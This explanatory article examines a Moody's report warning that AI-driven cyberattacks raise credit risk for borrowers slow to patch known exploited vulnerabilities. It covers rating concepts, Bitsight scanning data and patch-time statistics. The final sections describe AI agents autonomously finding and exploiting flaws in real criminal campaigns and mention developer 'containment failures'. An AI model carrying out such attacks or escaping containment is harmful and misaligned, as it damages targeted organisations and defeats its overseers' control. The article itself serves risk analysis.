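# Moody's warning that AI will raise borrowing costs for firms with weak cyberdefenses

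## What Moody's said and the terms needed to judge it

On 19 October 2026 Moody's Ratings, one of the three largest credit rating agencies, published a report on artificial intelligence and cyberattacks. Moody's expects AI to make attacks faster, more automated and more persistent. It judges that organizations slow to fix known software flaws face the greatest credit risk, meaning the risk that a borrower fails to pay what it owes. Over the following days, trade-press headlines recast this as a warning that companies with weak security would pay more to borrow.

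The second claim does not follow directly from the first, because a company can become a riskier borrower and still pay the same interest for years. Interest bills can also rise for reasons unrelated to hacking. Judging whether the warning applies to a particular borrower requires a few terms from credit and computer security.

### What a credit rating measures

A rating agency publishes opinions of how likely issuers are to repay their debt in full and on time. An issuer is any company, government or other body that sells bonds or has its debt rated. Moody's expresses its opinion as a grade on a scale of 21 steps, or notches, from Aaa at the top to C at the bottom. Grades of Baa3 and above count as investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds limit how much they hold below that level. Most ratings also carry a positive, stable or negative outlook, which is the agency's view of where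 the rating may move over the medium term. Moody's *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (April 2026) listed Microsoft at Aaa and the telecommunications firm Verizon at Baa1, both with stable outlooks. It listed Fortinet, which makes network security equipment, at Baa1 with a positive outlook, meaning Moody's thought an upgrade was more likely for Fortinet than for Verizon. An agency takes a "rating action" when it formally assigns or changes a rating or an outlook.

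Moody's defines credit risk narrowly, as the chance that an entity misses its contractual payments together with the loss to lenders if it does. The legal notice at the back of its reports adds that ratings do not address market value or price volatility. A Moody's rating therefore contains no forecast of the interest an issuer will pay, which lenders and bond investors decide.

Lenders set a company's interest rate by adding a spread to a benchmark rate, such as the yield on a government bond of the same length. If the benchmark is 4.00% and the company borrows at 5.50%, the spread is 1.50 percentage points, or 150 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). The spread mainly compensates lenders for the risk of not being repaid, so issuers with lower ratings usually pay wider spreads. If this company's spread widened to 190 basis points, each $100 million of new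 debt would cost it an extra $400,000 a year.

The benchmark also changes, which affects every borrower. In November, Business Standard's *Higher financing costs to weaken global credit conditions in 2027* (2026) reported that Moody's expects more expensive financing and high energy prices to strain borrowers generally next year, so even a company with flawless security may well pay more in 2027 than in 2026. Evidence for the cyber warning would have to come from the spread, and from a comparison with similar borrowers whose security is better.

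Moody's Investors Service, the group's American rating company, discloses that most of the issuers it rates agreed to pay for the rating before receiving it. Critics have long argued that this issuer-pays model gives an agency a reason to rate its customers too favorably, and the objection gained force after 2008, when highly rated mortgage securities collapsed. Moody's says it has policies to protect the independence of its ratings.

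On cyber risk, Moody's also has a second, opposing commercial interest. It owns a minority stake in Bitsight Technologies, a company that scans the Internet for weaknesses in other organizations' systems and supplied the patching data behind the warning. The wider Moody's group also sells help in measuring such weaknesses, according to its *Cyber risk* page. Moody's therefore gains commercially if boards and lenders come to treat scan results as a measure of credit quality. That is a reason to check the figures against sources with nothing to sell, though it doesn't make the data wrong.

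### Flaws, patches and known exploited vulnerabilities

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets an outsider take control of a system or read what is on it. A patch is an update that removes the flaw, and patching means installing that update. In a large company, this can require testing the update against dozens of connected systems and finding an hour when they can be switched off.

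There are far too many software flaws for anyone to treat them all as urgent. Moody's noted that the public register of disclosed vulnerabilities held more than 320,000 entries by March 2026 and had gained nearly 48,000 in 2025. Attackers use only a small share of these, so since 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept a much shorter list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which are flaws it has credible evidence that attackers have used in real attacks. That list had about 1,500 entries in February 2026. About a fifth of them are flagged for ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment.

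CISA lists a flaw only when there is clear guidance on how to deal with it, and in most cases recommends doing so within 21 days. This makes KEVs useful to a credit analyst, because an organization with an old KEV on its network has failed to fix a flaw that criminals are known to use, despite having instructions for fixing it. The organization may have a good excuse, such as a production line that cannot stop. But bad luck is not the usual explanation, though it might be for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers use before any patch exists.

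The Moody's warning about a KEV applies to the customer who has not installed the update, rather than the company that made the product. Microsoft has the highest possible credit rating, even though close to a quarter of the list concerns its products.

### The October report and its headlines

Moody's issued the October report under the number PBC_1496241. According to DIGIT's *Known Cyber Vulnerabilities Remain Exposed for 87 Days, Moody's Finds* (2026), the agency warned that defenses designed around human attackers may not hold against automated ones. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, gives the fullest account of the credit argument. It reports that Moody's sees the greatest credit risk in organizations with weak patching practices. Those with large digital networks are particularly exposed, because each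 additional system reachable from the Internet gives attackers another way in. Small and mid-sized companies, which many attackers used to ignore as not worth the effort, could become worthwhile targets as AI cuts the cost and effort of an attack.

Moody's also qualified its warning. It acknowledged that nobody has publicly documented a criminal campaign on the scale of what AI agents have done in developers' own tests. It said computing costs and restricted access to the best models are holding attackers back, though it thinks these barriers are probably temporary. "Well-resourced companies can offset the rising risk by investing in stronger defenses," Moody's wrote, as quoted in TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's* (2026).

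Taken together, these claims best describe a borrower with many systems facing the Internet, a slow patching routine and little money to improve it. Size alone doesn't identify such borrowers, because bigger companies have more systems to defend but also more money to defend them. A university or a regional telecommunications company might fit the description better than either a global bank or a small manufacturer. The phrase "greatest credit risk" ranks borrowers with weak patching above others but doesn't indicate how large their risk is.

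The headlines went further than this. TechTarget opened by saying Moody's warns that weak cyberdefenses "will increasingly drive up organizations' borrowing costs", and added that lagging security "will directly downgrade an organization's creditworthiness". Both phrases are the reporter's. TechTarget quoted two sentences from Moody's, the one about well-resourced companies and another predicting that companies that are weak at patching will "fall further behind", especially if their networks are large. Poireault quoted one more, about the age of the data. None of the three mentions interest, spreads or the cost of capital.

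Even "credit risk" reaches readers through paraphrases of Moody's. Poireault and TechTarget both used the phrase "greatest credit risk" in separately written articles, so it is very probably Moody's own. There is no similar evidence that Moody's used the phrase "borrowing costs". The day after TechTarget's article, its French sister publication ran *Selon Moody's, l'IA va faire grimper le coût d'une mauvaise posture* (Marchive, 2026), whose summary links weak cyber-resilience directly to more expensive credit. This seems to repeat TechTarget's interpretation within the same publishing group, so it should not count as independent confirmation. The phrase "capital cost linkage" in the TechTarget article comes from Rich Mogull, chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, who was explaining how security chiefs might use the warning to win budget.

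The coverage therefore does not establish that Moody's itself tied weak patching to higher interest rates. The agency's three earlier 2026 reports on the subject, from March, April and May, discuss creditworthiness throughout but never mention borrowing costs. Each carries the notice "This publication does not announce a credit rating action." None of the October coverage mentions a downgrade or a changed outlook for any issuer.

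"Directly downgrade" is also unclear, because poor security could lower a rating in two ways. The agency could respond to the financial damage from an attack, or it could judge a company's defenses poor and lower the rating before any attack. S&P Global, one of Moody's two main rivals, has said it treats cyber defenses as part of an issuer's risk management and could lower a rating if they lag, even without an attack. Moody's 2026 reports describe downgrades that respond to damage. In April it wrote that cyber incidents affect creditworthiness by disrupting business and running up repair and legal costs, all of which come after an attack.

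Several headlines led with the finding that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to disappear from issuers' networks, as though it were new. Moody's had published the figure in March, using Bitsight data from February 2026. In early April, Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws on its own, so the patching data predate the models that most alarmed Moody's. Poireault reported that Moody's acknowledged attackers may have become faster since February and remediation times may have changed too. Moody's did not say whether those times had risen or fallen, and companies also have the new tools.

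### How the warning developed

In 2015, Moody's said cyber risk was not a "principal ratings driver", according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Attacks on Private Sector a Growing Corporate Credit Risk* (2015). It compared attacks to natural disasters, which might trigger one of the stress scenarios its analysts already ran.

By 2026 Moody's was publishing on the subject every couple of months. Its annual outlook came first, and SecureWorld's *2026 Cyber Risk Outlook* (2026) covered it on 12 January. According to the trade publication Channel Dive, Moody's expected early signs of autonomous attacks that year but thought fully autonomous malware, which adapts to defenders as it runs, was three to five years away. In March, Moody's *AI is uncovering software bugs faster than firms can patch them* (2026) argued that AI adds to the backlog of unrepaired flaws while attackers need less and less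 time to exploit them, an argument the October report repeats. The April report measured how many issuers had old KEVs, by region and industry. In May, Moody's *Arms Race* (2026) looked at banks and called the credit implications of the new models "manageable for now".

In September, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reported from Moody's research that insurers were charging less for cyber cover. This seems at odds with the October headlines, since insurers, like lenders, have money at stake when a company is attacked. Since October, Moody's has also included cybersecurity in its 2027 outlook on AI and credit. Telecompaper's *AI investment boom will increase credit risks beyond technology in 2027* lists it alongside infrastructure spending, financing pressure and dependence on a few suppliers, and reports that Moody's expects AI to separate stronger from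 weaker companies within the same industry.

### From an unpatched flaw to a higher interest rate

For the headline to hold for a given borrower, five things have to be true of it.

1. It leaves flaws unpatched that attackers know how to use.
2. AI makes a serious attack on such a borrower more likely.
3. The attack costs it a significant amount of money, after insurance.
4. The loss weakens its ability to repay by enough that an agency lowers its rating or outlook.
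5. Lenders respond by charging a wider spread.

Moody's has argued for the first two claims at length and for the third in general terms. On the fourth, it has written that attacks can undermine creditworthiness, which is weaker than predicting downgrades. The fifth claim comes from the press.

Each step holds only some of the time, so the average effect shrinks along the way. In an invented example, a badly patched company has a 2% chance of a serious attack in any year, and one serious attack in five lowers its rating by a notch. Its yearly chance of a downgrade from an attack is therefore 0.4%. If AI doubles the number of attacks, that chance rises to 0.8%. If losing a notch adds 40 basis points to the spread, the extra 0.4% chance adds an average of 0.16 basis points, or about $1,600 a year on $100 million of debt. A company that does lose the notch pays an extra $400,000 a year on $100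 million of new borrowing. Real figures could be many times higher, and lenders usually charge more than the average loss for bearing a risk. Still, attacks can rise sharply while most borrowers' costs barely change.

An agency that follows the policy S&P Global describes could also go from the first step to the fourth with no attack in between. For a company without a rating, there is no fourth step, and a bank may price a loan on its own assessment of the company's security. This applies to many of the smaller firms in the October warning, which no agency rates. Every route starts with the borrower's unpatched flaws, some of which anyone can see by scanning the company's systems from the Internet.

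## Measuring a borrower's unpatched flaws from outside

Lenders can rarely inspect a borrower's network, but they can buy data on the part that faces the Internet. Moody's gets its data from Bitsight, whose customers also include insurers and asset managers. Moody's invested $250 million in Bitsight in a deal that valued the company at $2.4 billion and made Moody's its largest shareholder, according to the 2021 announcement, *Moody's and BitSight Partner to Create Integrated Cybersecurity Risk Platform*. Anyone applying Bitsight's patching times to a borrower needs to know how Bitsight collects its data and what it leaves out.

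### How Bitsight finds flaws and Moody's counts them

Bitsight's scanner, Groma, contacts systems across the Internet around the clock from more than 130 vantage points, according to Bitsight's *A Data-Driven Approach to Asset Discovery and Risk Measurement* (2024). Bitsight says the scanner covers more than four billion addresses. When a system responds, Groma records details such as which ports are open, how the system encrypts traffic and which version of a program it runs. From these details, Bitsight can often infer that the system has a known flaw.

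Edwards (2024) explains in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* that a flaw enters the data only if Bitsight can detect it over the Internet without exploiting it. That excludes most software on employees' laptops, along with flaws that an attacker could use only from the local network or with physical access. Bitsight could detect 195 KEVs during 2023, about a fifth of CISA's list. Moody's reported that by February 2026 the share had risen to roughly 35%, which is some 525 flaws.

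The missing 65% of KEVs matter less than their number suggests, at least for judging how easily a stranger could get in. If Bitsight can find a flaw in a system from outside, so can an attacker, and Moody's notes that criminals target such systems first. Still, a clean result means only that Bitsight found none of the 525 or so KEVs it looks for on the systems it believes belong to the borrower.

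A scan returns internet addresses rather than company names, so Bitsight links the addresses to organizations using domain registrations, security certificates and identifiers on websites. Its software assigns each link a confidence level, and its researchers decide the borderline cases. Moody's then matched two years of this data to about 9,500 issuers, including most of the companies and financial institutions it rates and many of the public bodies and infrastructure operators.

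Moody's counts each flaw on each system as a separate instance. One flaw on 30 servers makes 30 instances, so a high count may come from one neglected product rather than many separate failures.

The age of a flaw runs from the day Bitsight first detects it. Moody's treats a flaw as closed once Bitsight has gone 15 days without seeing it, and as open if Bitsight saw it within 60 days of the latest scans, unless there is more recent explicit evidence of a fix. A flaw last seen 30 days before the latest scan meets both rules, and Moody's doesn't explain which takes precedence. A flaw can also count as closed without a patch if the company switches off the server or moves it behind a firewall. This is reasonable, because outsiders can no longer reach the flaw.

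Moody's applies a stricter rule when it measures the size of an issuer's digital footprint, counting only critical systems that the issuer controls directly and excluding those it runs for customers. Bitsight decides which systems are critical from signs such as their web traffic and the kind of service they provide.

### How common old flaws are

About 60% of the issuers had at least one KEV visible from outside during 2025. In a typical month, close to 40% had one that was at least 45 days old, and more than a quarter had one that had been open for over a year. Close to 10% had a KEV older than 45 days that criminals have used in ransomware attacks. Among issuers with any KEV, Moody's found a median of 10 instances, and a quarter of them had more than 34.

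So many issuers have an old KEV that finding one is a poor warning sign. A lender who flagged every issuer with a KEV older than 45 days would flag nearly 3,800 of the 9,500, and nobody expects hackers to cause that many downgrades. Flagging only old ransomware KEVs would cut the list to fewer than 1,000, still far more than are likely to suffer serious financial damage.

It is also hard to tell from these figures whether patching is getting worse. Edwards found a KEV at 35% of more than a million organizations in 2023, while Moody's figure for 2025 was 60%. But Moody's rates mostly large organizations, and Edwards found that 85% of those with at least 50,000 employees had a detectable KEV. Bitsight also looked for a smaller share of CISA's list in 2023. A borrower's count can rise when a scanner starts detecting more flaws, even if nothing on the borrower's network has changed.

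The widest gap in the data is between large and small footprints. In an average month, 78% of the issuers in the top tenth by footprint had a KEV older than 45 days, compared with 7.2% in the bottom tenth. The number of systems alone could produce a gap of this size, even if larger organizations are no more careless. In an invented example where every system has a 1% chance of carrying an old KEV, a company with seven systems has about a 7% chance of having at least one, and a company with 150 systems has a 78% chance.

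Moody's found that, among non-financial companies, exposure follows the size of the footprint more closely than it follows annual revenue. A small regional business with hundreds of public-facing systems may therefore be more exposed than a much bigger company with few.

The share of issuers with old KEVs also varied widely by sector. It was highest among educational institutions, followed by telecommunications, media and entertainment, and technology hardware, all above 60% in an average month. Banks, utilities, oil and gas companies, real estate firms, and regional and local governments in advanced economies were all below a third. Moody's thinks regulation, older equipment and the difficulty of taking some systems offline explain part of the difference.

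Among advanced economies, Japan and Korea did worst, with more than half of issuers affected, and Australia and New Zealand did best. In Japan, 85% of non-financial companies were affected, compared with 41% of financial institutions. Moody's attributes this gap to aging systems at the non-financial companies and firmer supervision of the financial institutions. Size does not explain all of the regional difference. Among issuers in the top fifth by footprint, Japan's were still more exposed than those in North America, the UK and western Europe, and Australia's were the least exposed.

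To read one borrower's scan fairly, an analyst therefore starts by comparing it with scans of organizations similar in footprint, sector and country. Ten instances of unpatched flaws would be unremarkable at a university with thousands of public systems, but at a small bank they would be a reason to call the head of security.

### How quickly flaws disappear

Moody's also measured how long flaws stay visible from outside. The 87-day median in the October headlines is the time from Bitsight's first detection of a KEV until the flaw is no longer visible. In March, Moody's reported medians of 59 days for KEVs used in ransomware and 107 days for flaws that are not on CISA's list, so issuers do prioritize the dangerous flaws. In May, it reported that banks were faster than average, with a median of 69 days for KEVs.

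Against these times, Moody's sets the speed of attackers. The figures come from the security company Flashpoint, which tracks the average time from a flaw's public disclosure to its first known use in an attack. Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* puts that average at 745 days in 2020, 518 in 2021, 405 in 2022, 296 in 2023, 115 in 2024 and 44 in 2025. Estimates for 2026 are shorter still. Moody's chose its 45-day threshold for an "old" KEV because it is just longer than Flashpoint's latest average. (The May report credits the 44 days to "Moody's research", but it is the same Flashpoint figure and shouldn't count as a second source.)

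The 87-day and 44-day figures are not enough to conclude that attackers are twice as fast as defenders, because the two are only loosely comparable for several reasons.

Flashpoint's figure is an average and Moody's is a median. A few very late attacks can pull an average far above what is typical. If attackers use nine flaws after 5 days and a tenth after 400 days, the average is about 44 days and the median is 5. Real data seem to be lopsided this way. The security firm VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, and *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day they were published. Even a company that patched those flaws on the first day might have been too late.

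Flashpoint and Moody's also start counting at different points. Flashpoint counts from when a flaw becomes public, while Moody's counts from when Bitsight first detects the flaw on an issuer's system. Moody's says this is typically days or even weeks later, because Bitsight has to learn how to spot the flaw. Poireault missed this difference when he wrote that half of the flaws remain open three months after disclosure. The median would often be longer than 87 days if counted from disclosure, so Moody's calls its comparison conservative.

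Flashpoint stops counting at the first known attack on anyone, so its figure can understate how long a particular borrower has before its first attempted attack, which may come months later or never. The 44 days also cover only exploited flaws, which Flashpoint drew from its own database rather than CISA's list, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*.

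Flashpoint's downward trend may also be partly an artifact of how it dates flaws. Flashpoint doesn't explain whether it assigns a flaw to the year of its disclosure or the year of its first attack. If it uses the year of disclosure, recent averages will look short. When Flashpoint published the series in February 2026, a flaw disclosed in mid-2025 could have gone at most about eight months before its first attack, while one disclosed in 2020 could have gone more than five years. In that case, some of the fall from 745 days to 44 might disappear as late attacks on the newer flaws come in. The whole fall is unlikely to disappear, because attackers now use so many flaws immediately.

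To illustrate how the two figures combine, suppose issuers close KEVs at a constant rate, with half of those still open closing every 87 days. The share open after *t* days is then 0.5^(*t*/87). About 70% would still be open at day 44. If attackers became four times faster and struck at day 11, about 92% would still be open.

By the same calculation, banks, with a half-life of 69 days, would still have 64% of their flaws open at day 44 and 90% at day 11. Their advantage over the average issuer is six percentage points at day 44 but only two at day 11. Once attackers move within days, a half-life of 69 days is therefore little better than one of 87. To close 90% of its flaws by day 11, a company would need a half-life of about three days.

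Companies tend to fix the easy systems quickly and leave the harder ones unpatched for longer, so the constant rate probably overstates how many flaws are open early on and understates how many are open much later. At that rate, about 5% would still be open after a year, but Edwards found that some flaws never close.

Measurements taken inside company networks show much faster patching than Bitsight's. Qualys, whose scanning tools run on its customers' own systems, analyzed more than a billion repair records for Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports a median of nine days from detecting a KEV to closing it. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of instances were still open, up from 27% a year earlier, and about 9% were unlikely ever to be closed.

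| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's: 87 days | Bitsight first detects a KEV on an issuer's system | Bitsight no longer detects it | Median |
| Flashpoint: 44 days | The flaw becomes public | First known attack on anyone | Average |
| Abbasi: 9 days | Qualys detects a KEV on a customer's system | The customer closes it | Median |

The gap between nine and 87 days probably comes more from what each company counts than from any error. Qualys sees laptops and office software, much of which updates itself, and its customers have chosen to pay for a scanning tool. Bitsight sees servers and network equipment, which are harder to take offline, at organizations that may not know anyone is scanning them.

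The same Verizon study found that organizations remediated only 26% of KEVs, according to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with a nine-day median unless the two figures use different units. The 26% may cover only flaws that an organization had cleared from every affected system. A borrower that says it patches "in nine days" could thus be telling the truth and still have a serious backlog. It is useful to ask which systems the borrower's figure covers, when it starts counting the days, and how many flaws are still open.

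### Whether old flaws go with more attacks

Exposure matters to a lender only if exposed borrowers suffer more attacks, so Moody's tested this by sector. It compared the share of issuers in each sector that had a known exploited vulnerability (KEV) older than 45 days in February 2024 with the share that had at least one cyber incident in the following two years. It defined an incident as unauthorized access that led to a confirmed data breach or disrupted business. On average, sectors where more issuers had old KEVs also had more issuers with incidents. The same pattern held across regions, with Japan and Korea again at the top.

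Average patching speed, however, showed no clear relationship with incidents.

Moody's warns about organizations that are slow to patch, but on its own evidence, a sector's median number of days to fix a flaw is a poor guide to how often its members get hacked. Moody's offers a sensible explanation. The median describes the typical repair, while breaches tend to come from the few serious flaws that a company leaves open for a long time, any one of which is enough for an attacker.

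The number of new KEV instances matters as well as how fast a company closes them. If flaws are closed at a constant rate, a hypothetical company with 200 new instances a year and a half-life of 60 days has about 47 open on an average day, 28 of them older than 45 days. A second company with 10 a year and a half-life of 120 days has about five open, four of them that old. The first company looks safer when ranked by speed, but it gives attackers seven times as many old flaws to try.

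According to Moody's, IT software companies have a high share of old KEVs but one of the shortest median repair times. Edwards likewise found that larger organizations have more KEVs but fix them faster. Education and telecommunications, by contrast, are heavily exposed and slow to fix flaws.

In the sector test, a sector with many public-facing systems will have more old KEVs and also more other ways for attackers to get in. Moody's has found before that larger organizations suffer disproportionately many incidents. The number of exposed systems could therefore be driving both the old KEVs and the attacks, in which case fixing the old KEVs might reduce attacks by less than the correlation suggests. A pattern across sectors also may not hold between two companies in the same sector, which is the comparison a lender has to make.

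Better evidence on individual organizations comes from the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, which compared Bitsight's data on thousands of organizations that had suffered cyber incidents with its data on others that had not. Bitsight reported that fourteen of its measures had a statistically significant link to incidents, and that Patching Cadence ranked first. According to Bitsight, a measure counted as significant only if its entire margin of error fell on the side of worse scores among the organizations that had incidents.

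This supports the view that patching matters, but it doesn't show that patching speed is a useful measure. According to Bitsight, Patching Cadence combines how many systems have important flaws with how quickly the organization fixes them, so we can't tell from the ranking which of the two accounts for it. Bitsight also sells the measure and published the result.

Separate Marsh McLennan research gives speed somewhat more support. InsuranceNewsNet's *Groundbreaking research from Marsh McLennan reveals direct link between key cybersecurity controls* reported that one of the practices linked to lower cyber risk was patching high-severity flaws across the whole enterprise within seven days of a patch's release. This demanding standard may help explain why Moody's found nothing. The banks' median of 69 days is almost ten times as long, so a sector can patch faster than its peers and still be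 far too slow to keep attackers out.

For a particular borrower, the October warning makes most sense if "weak patching" means a stock of old, exploitable flaws that outsiders can reach. A lender should ask how many KEVs older than 45 days the borrower has, how old the oldest is, and how the total compares with those of organizations with a similar footprint. The median repair time is also useful, but a short one shouldn't reassure anyone if the stock is large.

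### What a scan from outside misses

Bitsight can observe almost none of the defenses that limit the damage after a break-in from the Internet, such as tested backups or a network divided so that an intruder on a web server can get no further. Without those divisions, the intruder might reach the payroll and the production line within hours. Two companies with identical scans can therefore fare very differently. Some of the old flaws Bitsight reports may also be less dangerous than they look, because, as Edwards points out, a company may have to keep a vulnerable system running and may have protected it in some other way.

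Many attacks don't involve a software flaw. Attackers began 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 study by exploiting one, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). That was the most common way in, but the rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password or a deceptive email. A borrower with no visible KEVs is still open to those attacks.

Scanners can also attribute a flaw to the wrong company. An Internet provider or hosting firm may own the address of a server that one of its customers runs and neglects. Bitsight warns that technology and telecommunications companies are overrepresented in its results for this reason. Bitsight's *Yoast Wordpress Seo 3.0.1 Global Footprint*, a count of one outdated website plug-in, lists 25 of its 28 sightings under technology, probably more because technology companies host websites than because they maintain them badly.

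Moody's removes customers' systems from its data where it can identify them. It considers this fairly easy for telecommunications networks and harder for universities, where equipment belonging to students, laboratories and the institution is often mixed. Education's place at the top of the sector ranking is therefore less certain than the other sectors' positions. Results for companies that have recently bought or sold a division are also worth checking, because ownership records can lag behind the deal.

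For smaller borrowers, a lender may be relying on a score based on similar companies instead of a scan of the borrower itself. Moody's brochure *Fortifying Risk Management with Advanced Cybersecurity Analytics* describes a score that groups more than 300 million organizations by shared characteristics and assigns each group a level of risk. Moody's offers it as a substitute where no Bitsight rating exists. Such a score may be a reasonable starting point for a portfolio of thousands of small loans, but a borrower could patch every system it owns without changing its score, because the score reflects the group.

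Checking a scan against the borrower's own list of systems may not settle doubts about it, because the list may be less reliable than the scan. Flashpoint, which sells products in this area, claims that most large organizations are lucky to have an accurate inventory of even a quarter of what they own. If Bitsight lists a server that the borrower doesn't recognize, it may have linked the server to the wrong company, or it may have found one that the borrower forgot about and hasn't been patching.

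## Judging how far AI raises the odds of an attack

A borrower's unpatched flaws do no damage until an attacker exploits them, and many companies carry old flaws for years without a serious attack. Moody's argues that AI is making attacks more likely. Lenders need a rough idea of how much more likely, because a 10% increase would barely matter to a loan, while a fivefold increase might change its terms.

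### What AI changes for attackers

AI can now do much of the work of breaking in through a software flaw. An attacker has to find the flaw, work out how to exploit it, and try the exploit on enough companies to reach one worth robbing.

Finding new flaws in well-tested software used to take rare skill and a lot of patience. In March, Moody's described how Google had used language models in 2024 to find flaws in code that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of automated testing. One flaw had probably been there for two decades. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software with very little human prompting. Anthropic's security team or outside researchers confirmed each one.

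Many attackers don't need to find a new flaw, because patches reveal existing ones. Anyone can compare a program before and after an update and see what its maker changed. Turning that information into a working exploit has usually required a specialist. Leroy Terrelonge, a Moody's analyst quoted in Actuarial Post's *PHP2Shell*, said AI reduces the expertise and effort involved and can produce an exploit within days.

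AI also makes it cheaper to attack many companies at once. A criminal gang can attack only so many networks a week by itself, but it can run as many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) as it can pay for. The main concern in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, is the speed, frequency and breadth with which attackers can find and use flaws, more than any new techniques. If this is right, familiar defenses should still work for the companies that have them, and the companies with the most to lose are those that were safe mainly because nobody had bothered to attack them.

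### Mythos, Glasswing and the rise in known flaws

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company judged that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It kept the model from the public and launched Project Glasswing, which gave access to organizations such as Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation so they could fix important software before attackers had similar tools. A week later, OpenAI released a comparable model to a limited group.

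Anthropic was describing its own product, but government testers also saw a jump. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest advances AISI has observed.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February, it estimated that the length of tasks the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That is almost a sixfold increase a year. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a little under threefold a year.

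By 22 May, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the main constraint had become checking, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

Public disclosures of flaws also rose, according to Moody's figures reported by Actuarial Post. The public register of disclosed flaws gained more than 72,800 entries, known as CVEs, between January and September 2026, up 106% from the same months of 2025. It gained nearly 15,000 in September alone, about twice the monthly average for January to August.

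Poireault reported that Microsoft broke its own record for security fixes in three consecutive monthly releases, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that October's release fixed more than 1,400 flaws. Microsoft bundles many fixes into a single update, which reduces the work for customers, but a company that takes months to install the update leaves all of those flaws open.

### Computing cost and restricted access

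Moody's expects both barriers it named, computing cost and restricted access to frontier models (the most capable ones), to be temporary. On access, it cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to seven months behind frontier models in hacking ability, compared with six to 10 months previously.

AISI itself gives the same numbers, which come from two tests. In the first, models attempted 70 short hacking tasks, some within reach of a technically minded novice and some that required an expert with at least 10 years' experience. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model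 released just under seven months before it.

The older gap of six to 10 months comes from AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on only two models, and AISI treats the network test as the weaker evidence. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so a model that does well on them might do much worse against a company with a competent security team.

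A lag of four to seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement would put an equally capable open-weight model between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this sort of extrapolation, because its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's jump. In a mid-November paper from the hedge fund Bridgewater, *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, Attar and Habib (2026) judged that freely available models were already dangerous. They thought that attackers still kept a human in the loop but that the models were close to making this unnecessary.

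Once such a model is public, its developer can't monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Restricted access therefore gives defenders some months to prepare, after which the protection ends for good.

Computing cost looks like the weaker of the two barriers. At developers' advertised prices, AISI found that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Runs of that length against 10,000 companies, one for each, would cost about $850,000, $460,000 and $12,000 respectively. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, and most runs against real companies would fail. But a successful ransomware gang could afford the two larger sums, and almost anyone could afford the smallest.

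### How many attacks already involve AI

Moody's wrote in October that nobody had documented a criminal campaign on the scale of developers' own tests, a reference to containment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Several security firms have since published accounts of AI agents in real attacks.

The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described an earlier case in which a criminal used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours. In early November, Microsoft published *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026). It had watched attackers use an AI hacking framework called ARTEX to search public code for the secret keys that applications use to log in. Agents then used those keys to act inside the organizations that owned them.

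Application Security Standards' *AI Attack Server Exposed* reports secondhand that Google's threat researchers found a server an attacker had carelessly left open, on which AI agents were finding and exploiting flaws without human help. According to the same account, Google saw attackers using the ARTEX framework and a similar one on a large scale.

*3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) described a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person at a keyboard and partly by an AI agent, the first of its kind that the security firm Bitdefender had investigated. Later in November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), written for Palo Alto Networks, reported several campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate break-ins. The agents relied on standard hacking tools, much as the IMF would expect.

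These cases don't clearly overturn what Moody's said, partly because there is no agreed measure of a campaign's scale. But by December criminals were using AI agents against real organizations, so the lack of a documented mega-campaign had become a poor reason for comfort. They got in with stolen passwords and exposed keys, which aren't software flaws, so patching doesn't stop attackers from using them.

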